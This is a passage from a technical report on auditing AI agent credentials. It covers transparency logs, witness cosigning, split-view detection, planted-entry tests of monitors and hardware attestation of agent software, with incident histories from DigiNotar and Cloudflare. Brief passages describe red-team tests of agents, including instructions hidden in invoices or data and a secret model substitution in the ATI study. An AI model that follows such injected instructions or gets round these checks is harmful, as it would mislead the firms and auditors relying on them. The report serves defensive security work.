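(With grants, the server still signs every token. The table leaves out signatures on tree heads for the first two methods.)

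Logging only grants, instead of every token, weakens the protection against forgery. The accounting system can require each token to refer to a logged grant, but an intruder with the issuer's key can forge a token that refers to a genuine grant. The forged token can't exceed that grant's scope. This limit helps if the grant only covers reading purchase orders, but much less if it covers payments.

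Batching keeps every credential in the log. With one-minute batches, each tree would hold 6,000 credentials, and a proof would need at most 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. The signed root and the proof together authenticate the credential, so it doesn't need a separate signature. A relying party can't verify the credential without the proof, so it can't accidentally accept one that was never in a tree.

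The saving is small with current signatures, which can be as short as 64 bytes, according to an IETF working group's draft on Merkle tree certificates for the web. It is much larger with signatures that should withstand quantum computers. Burls uses ML-DSA-65, whose signatures are 3,309 bytes long. Each day, signing 8.64 million tokens separately would produce 28.6 gigabytes of signatures, while signing once a minute would produce 4.8 megabytes.

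The disadvantage of batching is that agents have to wait for credentials. With one-minute batches, an agent that asks at a random moment waits 30 seconds on average for the batch to close, which is a tenth of a five-minute token's lifetime. Agents can request renewals early, but they can't always predict when they will need access to something new. One-second batches would mostly remove the delay, but they would require 86,400 signatures a day.

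A provider of this size would do well to log every token that can make payments or create credentials, but for read access, only the grants. This approach would produce 2.9 million entries a day if one of the three services handles payments. The firm with twenty copies of the invoice agent issues far fewer tokens, so it might as well log them all.

### Public and private logs

Anyone can read a public log, including criminals. *Credential Issuance Transparency* cites research showing that attackers crawl the web's certificate logs to find machines to scan. A public log of agent credentials would be more useful to them, because its scope and audience fields would show which agents can make payments and at which bank.

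A public log would also expose employees and business relationships. If a token in Maria's name appears every five minutes from nine until half past five, the log shows her working hours. A competitor could count a firm's agents, see which suppliers' systems they use and notice when the firm starts dealing with a new supplier. Replacing each name with its hash wouldn't help much, since anyone with a staff list could hash every name and compare the results with the log.

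A private log avoids these leaks but lets the operator decide who reads it. It is best for most firms to keep the entries private and give outsiders the signed tree heads, which reveal only the number of entries, the time and a hash. An auditor who later obtains the entries can check them against a tree head that the firm published before any investigation began. The firm can still refuse to hand over the entries, so a contract or regulation has to give the auditor the right to see them.

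If an entry contains personal data that needs to be deleted, the operator can delete the entry's text and keep its leaf hash, and every other proof will still work. However, somebody could guess the deleted text and test the guess against the hash. To make this impractical, the operator can include a long random value in each entry and delete it along with the text.

*Credential Issuance Transparency* describes a public log that only the people it concerns can read. Each entry contains a random number, a hash of that number combined with the user's secret identifier, and a hash of the credential. Users download the new entries and use their own identifier to recompute the first hash in each. If one matches but they don't recognize the credential hash, somebody has issued a credential in their name without their knowledge. Each entry takes 96 bytes, so even at the rate certificates are issued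 on the web, the log would grow by only 746 megabytes a day.

The user gives the relying party a zero-knowledge proof that the log entry and the presented credential belong to the same secret identifier, without revealing the identifier. Checking a proof took two milliseconds or less on an office laptop. Creating one took 1.4 seconds with SHA-256, or 0.028 seconds with a hash function designed for such proofs.

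The scheme would need changes to work for agents. It relies on identifiers that nobody can guess, whereas `spiffe://prod.example.com/finance/invoice-agent` is easy to guess, so each agent would need an additional secret identifier. Frequent renewal also takes a lot of computation. At 1.4 seconds each, proofs for 8.64 million tokens a day would require about 144 such laptops running around the clock, or three with the faster hash function. The entries also contain no scope or audience, so an auditor couldn't use the log to find out which agents can make payments, although an operator could discover that somebody had issued a credential in its agent's name.

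### Proposals and deployed systems

Several proposals apply these ideas to AI agents. Most are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless updated. They are not standards, and no working group has adopted the ones below. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) describes AGTP-LOG, the log for a proposed agent communication protocol. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala et al., 2026) describes a registry that ties agents to internet domain names.

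| Proposal | Status in early October 2026 | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle Tree Agent Certificates | Individual draft, expires 22 January 2027 | Each agent identity credential, in batches |
| AGTP-LOG | Individual draft, expires 27 November 2026 | Creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation of agent identities |
| Agent Name Service | Individual draft, expires 15 October 2026; GoDaddy runs a live service | Registrations and later changes to them |
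| Credential Issuance Transparency | Research prototype | Each identity credential issued to a person, in blinded form |

The draft "Merkle Tree Agent Certificates" comes closest to logging every issuance. Each log entry has six fields: a format version, the agent, its sponsor, its scopes, and the start and end of its validity. It omits the audience, the attestation result and the parent credential. The agent's side declares the scopes, and Burls warns relying parties not to treat them as evidence of how the agent behaves. A credential is a bearer credential unless the issuer ties it to a key and the relying party demands proof of possession. Credentials cannot be revoked before they expire.

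The draft also gives outsiders no way to list the entries in a tree. A relying party can verify that a credential is present, but an auditor can't see what else the issuer created, even though the main purpose of an issuance log is to make that visible. Burls has published a working verifier, which in tests rejected a corrupted signature, a substituted issuer key and an altered entry. The released version does not yet check witness signatures or possession of a key. The system is still experimental, since the issuing software publishes its roots on an Ethereum test network with a development key.

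Hood's AGTP-LOG draft requires entries for changes to an agent's identity but lets each deployment decide whether to log certificates. A compliant log could therefore show that the invoice agent was created in January but contain nothing about its access since then.

Hood argues that the audited party can't forge its own record, because the platform that runs the log signs every entry and the agent never has the key. That holds if the auditor suspects the agent, but the log offers no protection if the auditor suspects the platform, because only the platform may submit entries. Hood's draft also says that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires cryptographically verifiable provenance, but the article requires only automatic recording of events.

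Two of the draft's rules appear to conflict. An agent's identifier is a hash of its founding document, which must contain the log's receipt. But the log may accept the document only if its hash matches the identifier, and that hash can't be computed until the log has issued the receipt. Leaving the receipt out of the hash, as the web does with precertificates, would fix this.

The **Agent Name Service** is the most widely available of the systems. The domain name seller GoDaddy (2025) opened its API to developers in November 2025. GoDaddy's public registry shows each agent's certificate fingerprints and a summary of its Merkle proof. Burls describes the registry's underlying log as a production system.

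Courtney and colleagues want to prevent two kinds of deception: an impostor that registers a domain resembling a supplier's, and a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. A registration authority confirms who controls the domain, and every change to an agent's software requires a new version number, certificate and log entry. The log therefore shows which version the supplier declared and when, but not whether the supplier declared every change. It also has no entries for the tokens an agent obtains after registration.

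Checking the log is also optional. Under the draft's three levels of verification, a Bronze client checks only certificates, a Silver client also checks certificate details in the domain's DNS records, and only a Gold client checks the log. An impostor with a valid certificate but no log entry would get past a Bronze client, so clients that send money should require Gold.

A firm that wants to log its agents' access tokens has to design its own log entries for now, but it doesn't have to write the log software. The prototype for *Credential Issuance Transparency* uses Trillian, an open-source program that applies the log design used for web certificates to any kind of data. The harder part is getting services such as mail and accounting to refuse tokens without a receipt, because until they do, an intruder with the issuer's key can bypass the log.

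## Checking that the log is honest and that someone reads it

A receipt shows the accounting system that a token is in the log, but not that the auditor sees the same log. An operator who wants to hide a token can keep two versions of the log, put the token in one, and show the other to anyone who might object. Even if everyone sees the same log, a token that should not have been issued can go unnoticed unless somebody compares the entries with what the issuer should have created.

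### One log with two histories

Suppose the accounting system and the auditor both saved the log's tree head, root n1-2, when the log had two entries. The operator then issues a token that lets the invoice agent change suppliers' bank details, which the access policy forbids. The accounting system refuses tokens without a receipt, so the operator has to log this one as entry 3. The operator builds another tree for the auditor, in which entry 3 is an ordinary token for reading purchase orders.

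```
 Shown to the accounting system       Shown to the auditor

          root A                            root B
         /      \                          /      \
     n1-2        n3-4                  n1-2        m3-4
     /  \        /  \                  /  \        /  \
   h1    h2    h3    h4              h1    h2    m3    h4
```

The accounting system receives h4 and n1-2 as an inclusion proof for the forbidden token. It computes h3, n3-4 and root A, which matches the signed tree head it holds. The auditor receives m3-4 as a consistency proof, computes hash(01 ‖ n1-2 ‖ m3-4) and gets root B, which matches the auditor's own signed tree head. The auditor can download all four entries and find nothing wrong. This is a split view, and neither party can detect it alone, because each can only compare the log with what it saw before.

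They can detect it by comparing tree heads. Both heads give a size of four but the roots differ, and an append-only log has only one root at each size. The signatures prove that somebody with the log's key signed both, so the operator can only claim that someone stole the key. If the auditor's tree has grown to six entries, they have to ask the operator for a consistency proof from root A to the newer root. The operator can't produce one but could blame a technical fault for the failure, so two conflicting heads of the same size are better evidence.

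The operator also has to keep the two audiences apart forever, because any later comparison exposes the split. *Fortress* (2026) describes this as the eventual detection model, in which either all participants see the same data or the honest ones eventually find out that they don't. They may find out long after a five-minute token has expired.

### Witness cosigning

A witness is an independent party that signs a log's tree head after checking that it extends the one the witness signed before. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains the method, which works like this for an agent credential log:

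1. The log adds new entries and signs a tree head.
2. It sends the head to each witness with a consistency proof from the last head that the witness signed.
3. The witness checks the log's signature and the proof against its saved size and root.
4. If both are valid, the witness saves the new head and returns its own signature, called a cosignature. Otherwise it refuses.
5. The log puts the cosigned head into the receipt.
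6. The accounting system and the auditor each check that enough witnesses have signed before they trust any proof based on that head.

In the example, a witness that has signed root A at size four will refuse to sign root B. The auditor must require cosignatures too, or the operator can give the auditor a head that no witness has seen.

Witnesses don't read the entries. As transparency.dev points out, a witness to a log of device software can't tell whether the software is legitimate. Likewise, a witness to a credential log will cosign a tree even if it contains forbidden tokens. Since a witness needs only tree heads and proofs, a firm can use a witness it wouldn't trust with its staff's names.

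Suppose a log has M witnesses and a reader requires signatures from N of them. To present a split view, the operator needs N signatures on each of two heads, or 2N in total. An honest witness signs only one of the two heads, but a dishonest one can sign both, so with d dishonest witnesses the operator can collect at most M + d signatures. The attack therefore needs at least 2N − M dishonest witnesses.

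| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 15 | 11 | 7 | 4 |

A bare majority is a poor choice, since one dishonest witness can defeat a threshold of three of five, or even eight of fifteen. Five of seven seems a good starting point when witnesses must cosign each log head before the issuer can release a token, because two witnesses can fail without stopping the agents.

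These figures assume that the witnesses are independent of the operator and of one another. If the operator can choose seven of its own subsidiaries as witnesses, requiring five signatures adds no protection. Burls says that a witness isn't independent when the same authority runs it and the issuer, and that the witness in the MTAC draft doesn't prevent split views. The draft also requires relying parties to take witness keys from their own list, never from material supplied with a credential. Otherwise the operator could create a new key, call it a witness key and include it in the receipt.

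Counting devices can also mislead. ArmoredWitness, a network of purpose-built witness devices, had 15 devices with custodians around the world, but transparency.dev counts the network as a single "reputational unit" because one Google team is behind it. Few other public witnesses are available. The same team's transparency.dev page warns that its development witnesses should not be relied on for any reason, and Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another test service, which picks up new logs from shared lists every 15 minutes. These are good for trying out the software, but for production the firm in the invoice example could ask its bank, outside auditor, insurer and a few large customers to run witnesses, and let the relying parties decide which to count.

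An operator can also hide recent entries by showing the auditor an old tree head with valid cosignatures. The auditor should reject heads older than a few minutes. In the MTAC draft, the witness signs the number of the latest batch, so anyone who later sees a lower number knows the sequence is incomplete.

### Gossip between clients

Log users can also compare tree heads among themselves, which is called gossip. In *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable records of conversations with language models, two of a user's devices exchange their signed views of the account. The result is either "consistent" or "fork detected", with evidence that a third party can check offline.

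Witnesses can stop a split view before anyone accepts the token, while gossip can only reveal it afterwards. Gossip also fails if an attacker controls a client's network connection and blocks the exchange. It never became common on the web because browsers have no standard way to contact one another, and home routers and firewalls hinder direct connections between them. Gossip may be easier with agents because the firm's tokens go to only a few services with known addresses, and each could send its latest tree head to the auditor every hour.

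The services should send the credentials themselves as well as the tree head. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) formally tests whether the web's system identifies the guilty party when a browser accepts a false certificate. With Certificate Transparency alone, it does so only if the logs are honest. Gossiping tree heads exposes a dishonest log, but a monitor that never receives the certificate the log hid can't tell whether the certificate authority did anything wrong. Sending the monitor the certificates solves this if the monitor is honest.

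In Chrome's limited version of this, users who opt in send Google a random sample of the certificates they encounter, along with the log operators' promises to include them. If a client checks each certificate with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of n hidden ones is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a 1% sampling rate, an intruder who uses 20 hidden tokens has only an 18% chance of being caught. Chrome samples partly because certificates reveal which sites people visit. The firm's accounting system has less need to limit what it reports, so it could send the auditor the log entry and receipt for every token it accepts, but not the token itself.

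### Reading the entries

A monitor reads each new entry and looks for credentials that should not exist. It needs a reliable account of what the issuer was supposed to issue, which Treitz calls ground truth. On the web, a site's owner knows which certificates they ordered. For the invoice agent, that information is spread over several lists.

| Question about each entry | List to compare it with | Entry that should raise an alarm |
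|---|---|---|
| Does this agent exist? | Approved copy of the SPIFFE registry | A token for `/finance/invoice-agent2` |
| May it have this access? | The access policy, A-1 | A scope for changing suppliers' bank details |
| Was it running? | The orchestrator's record of running copies | A token for copy 07 an hour after it shut down |
| Did it ask for this? | The harness's record of its requests, stored on another machine | Two tokens where the harness requested one |

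The lists should be kept where the issuer's administrators can't edit them, since anyone who adds a false agent to both the issuer and the list will raise no alarm. Changes to the lists also need to reach the monitor promptly. If the update adding a new copy of the agent arrives a day late, the copy's first 288 tokens will all look suspicious, and somebody will probably switch off the alerts.

### What happened on the web

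The 2011 breach of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, led to Certificate Transparency. The Dutch government commissioned the security company Fox-IT to investigate the breach further. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), Fox-IT's report, found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June, reached the network of certificate servers on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July.

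DigiNotar had a kind of monitor, an automatic daily check that compared issued certificates with the company's administrative records, but it wasn't working. When staff restored it on 19 July, nine days after the first false certificate was issued, it immediately found a mismatch. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find and by the end of July believed it had contained the attack.

DigiNotar had missed a false certificate for Google's domain. On 28 August, a Gmail user posted a warning that Chrome had displayed, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. Chrome caught it because the browser had extra rules about which certificates to accept for Google's sites. The user's post came 49 days after the first false certificate and 40 days after DigiNotar's own discovery. Status checks on the Google certificate had come from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran,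 where an attacker was intercepting users' traffic.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but could not establish the full number. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs, so the absence of suspicious entries could not rule out other false certificates. The certificate software could also have produced false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. A monitor of agent credentials should therefore compare each credential's hash or public key as well as its identifier.

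Certificate Transparency gave outsiders the public record that DigiNotar's customers had lacked, and it later helped expose false certificates from Symantec. But the record only helps if someone reads it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts how the company overlooked twelve certificates for that address, which millions of devices use to look up website names. Fina, a certificate authority, issued them between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing and that somebody had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

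All twelve certificates were in public logs. Cloudflare runs its own logs and sells a service that alerts customers to such certificates, yet it declared an incident only on 3 September 2025, 563 days after the first was issued. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses. It also hadn't switched on alerts for all its domains, because it had too many legitimate certificates to review by hand and too little filtering.

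Staff also misjudged two reports from outside, which came through Cloudflare's vulnerability reporting programme on 2 September and early on 3 September. The team saw a post on a public mailing list at 10:59 UTC on 3 September. By 12:23, less than an hour and a half later, it had found nine of the twelve certificates.

Cloudflare itself said that even this late discovery depended on luck. Browsers require proof that a certificate was logged, but most programs that use 1.1.1.1 for lookups don't, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked in those that trusted Fina. An unlogged agent credential would likewise work with any service that trusts its issuer and doesn't require a receipt.

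### Detection when tokens last five minutes

Fina had revoked five of the twelve certificates within 33 minutes, one of them after 59 seconds. A daily check would almost certainly have found each of these already revoked, and it would find nearly every five-minute token already expired. If a monitor reads the log once an hour, a token issued at a random moment has an 8% chance (5/60) of still being valid at the next reading. With a daily reading, the chance is 0.3%.

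Reading the log every minute leaves an average of four and a half minutes to act, which is too short for a person but enough for software to send the bank a request to refuse the token. But an attacker with a script can send a payment in a second or two, so even a fast monitor will often be too late.

The firm can prevent the loss by making the bank hold each large payment until a monitor has checked the token. The issuer logs each token before releasing it, so a monitor that reads the log every ten seconds could check it in time. The bank should require a signed approval from the monitor, because if it treated silence as approval, every payment would go through while the monitor was broken. With this rule, payments stop whenever the monitor does. A one-minute wait is acceptable for an invoice due in thirty days, but it would be impractical for every read of a mailbox.

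For everything else, the log helps hold people accountable after the event. Cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes a log as a way for its operator to stake its reputation in exchange for time, so others can check the entries later, by hand if necessary. An investigator can still use the log entry to trace a forbidden token to its source a week later. The firm can then close that route before the attacker obtains another token, try to recover the money, and dismiss or sue whoever was responsible. Someone who expects to be identified may also decide not to try. None of this undoes what the attacker did with the token, and an attacker in another country may not care about being identified.

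### Who has a reason to watch an agent's credentials

A website's owner has both the motive and the knowledge to watch for false certificates, because impostors harm the owner and the owner knows which certificates are real. With agents, the motive and the knowledge often belong to different organisations. The operator knows which agents exist, but the resource owner, whose money or data the agent can reach, suffers the loss.

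| Watcher | Reason to watch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A thief could use its agents' names and access | Has little reason to report its own excesses |
| Resource owner | Its money or data is at risk | Doesn't know which agents the operator runs |
| Auditor | A fee and a professional reputation | Usually arrives long after the token has expired |
| Regulator | A legal duty | Has few staff and no list of expected credentials |

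In the invoice example, the firm runs the agent and owns the ledger, so its position is much like that of a website's owner. A vendor whose agent works inside customers' systems is in a different position, because it may have reason to hide excess access that its own monitor finds. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for failing to promptly tell customers or the authorities about a breach that its own check had found.

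The resource owner is the best party to take primary responsibility for monitoring the log, because it has the most to lose if nobody does and can refuse a token immediately. It needs the log entries for its own systems and a signed list, provided in advance, of the agents and scopes to expect. A vendor that later adds an agent would have to update the list, and the resource owner could object. The operator should still watch for tokens issued in its agents' names at every service, since each resource owner sees only its own part of the log.

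Germany's federal government plans something similar for access between public bodies. *Trust in Protocols, Not Institutions* (Lane, 2026) describes the design, which records changes to broad permissions in a transparency log so that the participating operators can check for themselves whether each change was legitimate. The central log contains no personal or organisational data. Details that identify people stay in protected local logs, so a monitor also needs access to those logs to find out whose permissions changed.

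Many resource owners will be small businesses or individuals who never read a log. A mail provider, for example, could tell them when a new agent gains access to their mailbox, much as it might report a login from a new phone. An auditor can test whether the operator and the larger resource owners are monitoring the log. A regulator doesn't have the lists it would need to check millions of tokens, so it is best placed to require access to the log, collect tree heads and punish operators that ignore alarms.

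### Testing monitors with planted entries

A monitor that finds nothing may be working well, or it may have stopped, like DigiNotar's daily check. Treitz points out that a monitor can also receive a false certificate and "sleep", and outsiders can't distinguish this from never having received it. An auditor can find out by planting entries that should raise an alarm:

1. **Get permission and choose safe names.** The operator and the affected resource owners agree to the test in writing. The auditor uses only names and accounts that they control. Fina's mistake was to issue its test certificates for somebody else's address.
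2. **Prepare the entries in secret.** They should include an unknown agent, a forbidden scope, a token for a copy that isn't running, a reused identifier with a different key, and an unusual format, since Cloudflare's alerts failed on exactly that. The auditor adds some decoys, which look odd but are legitimate, such as a token for a copy that the firm approved an hour earlier.
3. **Make the credentials harmless.** Each one should be bound to a key that the auditor has destroyed, and should give access only to an empty test account.
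4. **Deposit a sealed list.** The auditor gives a third party a hash of the planned entries before the test. Nobody can then explain away a real intrusion as part of the exercise.
5. **Plant the entries through the normal issuing route** at random times, including nights and weekends.
6. **Measure each delay,** from the log entry to the alert, from the alert to a person's response, and from there to the moment when services refuse the credential.
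7. **Open the list and label the test entries** by adding a new entry for each one to the log.

The decoys measure false alarms, which can wear out a security team. Seyedkazemi Ardebili used the same method to test a tool that removes secrets from records of agent runs. After repairs, the tool caught all 14 types of planted credential and left all 9 decoys in place. An error in the test material had invalidated an earlier result, so a second person should check the planted entries before the test begins.

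Even if a monitor catches all 20 planted false entries in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If it catches all 60 in a longer test, that limit falls to 5%. Both figures assume that real false entries resemble the planted ones, which a clever attacker will try to prevent.

Every day, the firm should also plant one entry that should clearly trigger an alarm, at a time the monitor's staff don't know. If no alarm follows, the monitor is broken. This test would have revealed the fault in DigiNotar's check within a day. The auditor can test how staff respond by sending a report of a false credential through the firm's public reporting form and timing the reply.

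To test whether a split view would be detected, the auditor needs a separate log with its own key. The auditor signs two conflicting tree heads for the same tree size, gives one to the monitor and the other to a relying party, and checks whether they notice the conflict when they compare tree heads. The test should not use the production key, because the two signed heads would be indistinguishable from proof of real misconduct.

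## Tying credentials to attested hardware

Each entry in the issuance log records the information the issuer had about the agent's software when it issued the credential. So far, that information has come from other software on the same machine. An intruder who controls the invoice agent's server can copy the harness's private key and make any program pass SPIRE's process checks. A firm can use hardware to make the key much harder to copy, to give the issuer a hard-to-forge report on the agent's software, or both.

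### Holding keys and reporting on software

A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a security chip that can create a private key and never release it in usable form. The harness sends the TPM data and gets back a signature, so a thief who copies the server's disk and memory still can't sign anything elsewhere. The TPM protects only the keys it holds. Under SPIFFE, the node agent creates the harness's key in ordinary memory, so using a TPM to prove the machine's identity doesn't protect that key. To protect it, the operator has to put the AI agent's own key in the TPM.

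A TPM can also report which software the machine has loaded. During start-up, each program hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM. The TPM then updates one of its registers:

- new value = hash(old value ‖ measurement)

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) combines measurements of a machine's components in a hash chain, so the final register value depends on every component and on their order. On request, the TPM signs the register values with a key it holds. Other components collect the measurements, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *RFC 9334*, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation. The TPM accepts what they send, so the first component in the sequence has to be one that an intruder can't change, such as code in read-only memory.

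In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the machine's memory so the cloud provider's own software can't read it. The processor also measures the machine's initial contents and signs reports about them. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Protected environments like these are also called enclaves or trusted execution environments.

| | TPM | Confidential virtual machine |
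|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's private key is | In the chip | In encrypted memory |
| What can use the key | Any program with permission to call the chip | Code inside the virtual machine |
| What the report covers | Components measured since start-up | Initial contents, plus whatever the software inside measures later |
| What an intruder who controls the host's operating system can do | Use the key but not copy it | Stop the virtual machine but not read its memory |

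The harness can still read a key held in a confidential virtual machine's memory, and the processor wouldn't stop the harness from sending the key elsewhere. The issuer relies on having approved code that doesn't do this, so a confidential virtual machine protects a key properly only if somebody also checks the software report.

### From a fresh challenge to a certificate

RFC 9334 divides remote attestation into roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values, which are the approved measurements, and with endorsements, in which a manufacturer vouches for its hardware. The relying party acts on the verifier's result. When the invoice agent needs a certificate, the relying party in this sense is the firm's certificate authority, because it decides whether to issue one. With the agent in a confidential virtual machine, the steps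 are:

1. **Measurement.** The processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents. Each layer of software then hashes the next, up to the harness, its system prompt and its tool list.
2. **Key creation.** The harness creates a key pair inside the virtual machine.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. **Report.** The harness gives the processor the nonce and a hash of its public key. The processor signs both together with the initial measurement, and the harness sends the result to the verifier with the later measurements.
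5. **Comparison.** The verifier traces the signature to the manufacturer, checks the nonce and compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. **Release.** The verifier signs its result, and the certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate for the public key in the report.

Without the public key in step 4, an intruder could obtain a genuine report from a clean machine and use it to request a certificate for a different key.

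The mail service and the accounting system check the certificate as usual and don't receive the report, so the firm can add attestation without changing either service. Birkholz and colleagues compare this arrangement to a passport, which one authority issues after checking the evidence and others accept. In their alternative, the background check, the relying party itself forwards the evidence to a verifier. A bank might prefer this method for large payments because it would get a new verdict each time.

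The same steps can deliver secrets that the firm didn't issue. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, describes attestation as a basis for deciding whether to release secrets or authorise tool access. In the invoice example, a vault could encrypt the bank's payment key so that only the attested virtual machine could read it.

A nonce proves that the hardware signed the report after the challenge, but the measurements in it may be much older. A server that started in January can produce a fresh signature in March over measurements taken in January. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that the attester's state can change immediately after it produces a report. Restarting the harness every night and issuing one-hour certificates would reduce both problems.

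The verifier must also check that the machine belongs to the firm. A manufacturer's endorsement covers every genuine chip, including those in an attacker's machines. The firm should therefore list its own machines and reject reports from any others.

### What to measure in an agent

The attestation report should cover at least four components, because a hash of the harness alone would not change if the model or the system prompt did.

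| Component | What to measure | Change this would reveal | Change this would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Hash of the program and its libraries | A build without the approval step | An attack through a bug in the approved build |
| Model | Hash of the weights, or the requested name if another company hosts it | A substituted weights file | New weights behind the same hosted name |
| System prompt | Hash of the complete text | An overnight rewrite | Instructions hidden in an invoice |
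| Tool list | Hash of each tool's description, code and address | A new payment tool | Changed behaviour at a remote tool's existing address |

If the harness downloads its prompt after starting, the measured part of the harness must hash the prompt before using it. Otherwise the attestation report will be accurate but won't cover the prompt that directs the agent.

Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested such checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, a design that lets one organisation check another's agents. They ran each attack up to 75 times across five models in a simulated group of organisations. When they secretly replaced the approved model with GPT-3.5-Turbo, checking the model stopped every attempt. No other defence did, because the substitute carried out the task as normal. Checking the system prompt raised the share of attacks stopped from 27% to 100%, and checking a tool raised it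 from 81% to 100%. Without these checks, attacks were stopped mostly because the models refused to follow harmful instructions.

The system stopped malicious instructions hidden in data 52% of the time, with or without the checks. The checks also used no hardware. Ordinary code made the comparisons in the same process as the agent and identified the tool by its module and function names, so it would probably miss altered code under the same names. The software that Nguyen and Husain released relies on reports from the agent's own host, so a compromised host can submit false ones, which a signed hardware report is meant to prevent.

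### Models behind another company's API

Only the provider of a hosted model can show which version answered a request. The firm can still measure the harness, the address it calls and the model name it requests, and the harness can check the provider's certificate to confirm that it is connected to the genuine service.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a developer prove to users that a particular open-source safety filter checked an agent's response. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside API, so the enclave couldn't measure the model. For one of the filters, the measured program called the classifier Llama Guard 3 through another company's service. A valid report showed that the enclave ran code that calls the classifier, but not that Llama Guard 3 answered.

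Jin and colleagues let whoever checks the report decide whether to trust the outside services. A model provider could offer better evidence by running the model on attested hardware and giving customers the attestation reports. Until it does, the operator should record the model version that the provider returns and label it as the provider's own statement. The operator could instead run an open-weight model and measure it directly, though that model may be less capable.

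### Keeping the approved values up to date

Every legitimate update changes a measurement, and agents change often. Suppose the firm's twenty copies are partway through several updates and are running a mix of four harness builds, three operating system versions, five prompts and two tool lists. If the report combines everything into one hash, the verifier needs up to 120 approved values (4 × 3 × 5 × 2). If it lists each component separately, the verifier needs only 14, but it must also reject untested combinations.

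Somebody has to add each new value before the update reaches the agents. If a developer fixes a dangerous prompt while the approver is asleep, the corrected agents can't get credentials, but agents running the dangerous version still can. If this keeps happening, the firm will be tempted to let the release system approve its own builds. An intruder who controls that system could then approve malicious software.

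A sensible compromise is to require a second person's signature for changes to the harness and tool list, and to let a small on-call team approve changes to prompts. The firm also has to remove old values from the list of accepted values, or an intruder can load an old harness with known flaws and still pass attestation. It should record every addition and removal in the issuance log, so that an auditor can see which values were accepted on a given day and who approved them.

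### What researchers have built

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, the most complete design among recent work on attested agents. Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and the model on a confidential GPU, which protects its own memory. A user first sends a nonce and gets back a report covering the platform, the GPU and a new public key. The user and the platform then agree on an encryption key. Each result comes with a further report covering the agent's code, the model, any adapters (small sets of weights that adjust the model), the access policy, the input and the output.

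Measuring everything each time would be slow. In tests on AMD and Nvidia hardware, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the input and output about 0.2. Omega therefore stores the measurements that haven't changed and adds only the new ones. It was 7% slower on average than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers.

These tests left out an important part of Omega's design, which is to run agents at a lower hardware privilege level than the platform so that a compromised agent can't read the platform's memory. The prototype had no such isolation, and Bodea and colleagues also ran it without the trusted boot that measures the platform as it starts. They estimated that the isolation would slow agents by at most 0.03%, but did not test whether it works. Until somebody does, a firm should not rely on Omega to keep one agent's credentials from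 another.

Proof-of-Guardrail is more limited, but Jin and colleagues ran the whole process on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated computing environments. The measurement covers the public filter and the program around it, but not the developer's private agent, which loads afterwards. Checking the attestation reports detected all 10 changes to the filter's code, all 100 corrupted reports and all 100 altered responses. Running in the enclave slowed the filters and responses by 25% to 38%.

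Creating a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The provider with 10,000 agents issues 100 tokens a second, so checking a new report for each token would take about half of one processor core. Attesting every token therefore looks practical. The larger expense is the machine, which costs $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the enclave needs more memory. For the firm's twenty copies, that is about $2,800 a month instead of $150. The increase would be smaller for a firm that already uses larger machines.

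Two other proposals tie hardware reports more closely to an agent's actions. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) addresses the weakness of a log signed by the same agent whose actions are in question. Its design includes a hash of each recorded outcome in the TPM's signed report, so nobody can later attach a different outcome to that report. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes binding each action token to the enclave's measurement, which should prevent a compromised host from replaying the token.

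| Design | What the researchers tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Omega (Bodea and colleagues) | Attestation and agent performance on AMD and Nvidia hardware | Isolation by privilege level, and trusted boot |
| Proof-of-Guardrail (Jin and colleagues) | The full process on AWS Nitro Enclaves | Attestation of the outside model |
| Bound action records (Sokolov) | Detection of a changed measurement, a replayed report and a forged outcome, on a software imitation of a TPM | A real TPM and a real model file |
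| ATI (Nguyen and Husain) | Checks on the model, prompt and tool in a simulation | Hardware reports |
| EHV (Sharma) | A small mathematical model of the enforcement rules | Performance on real enclave hardware |

### What a correct report leaves out

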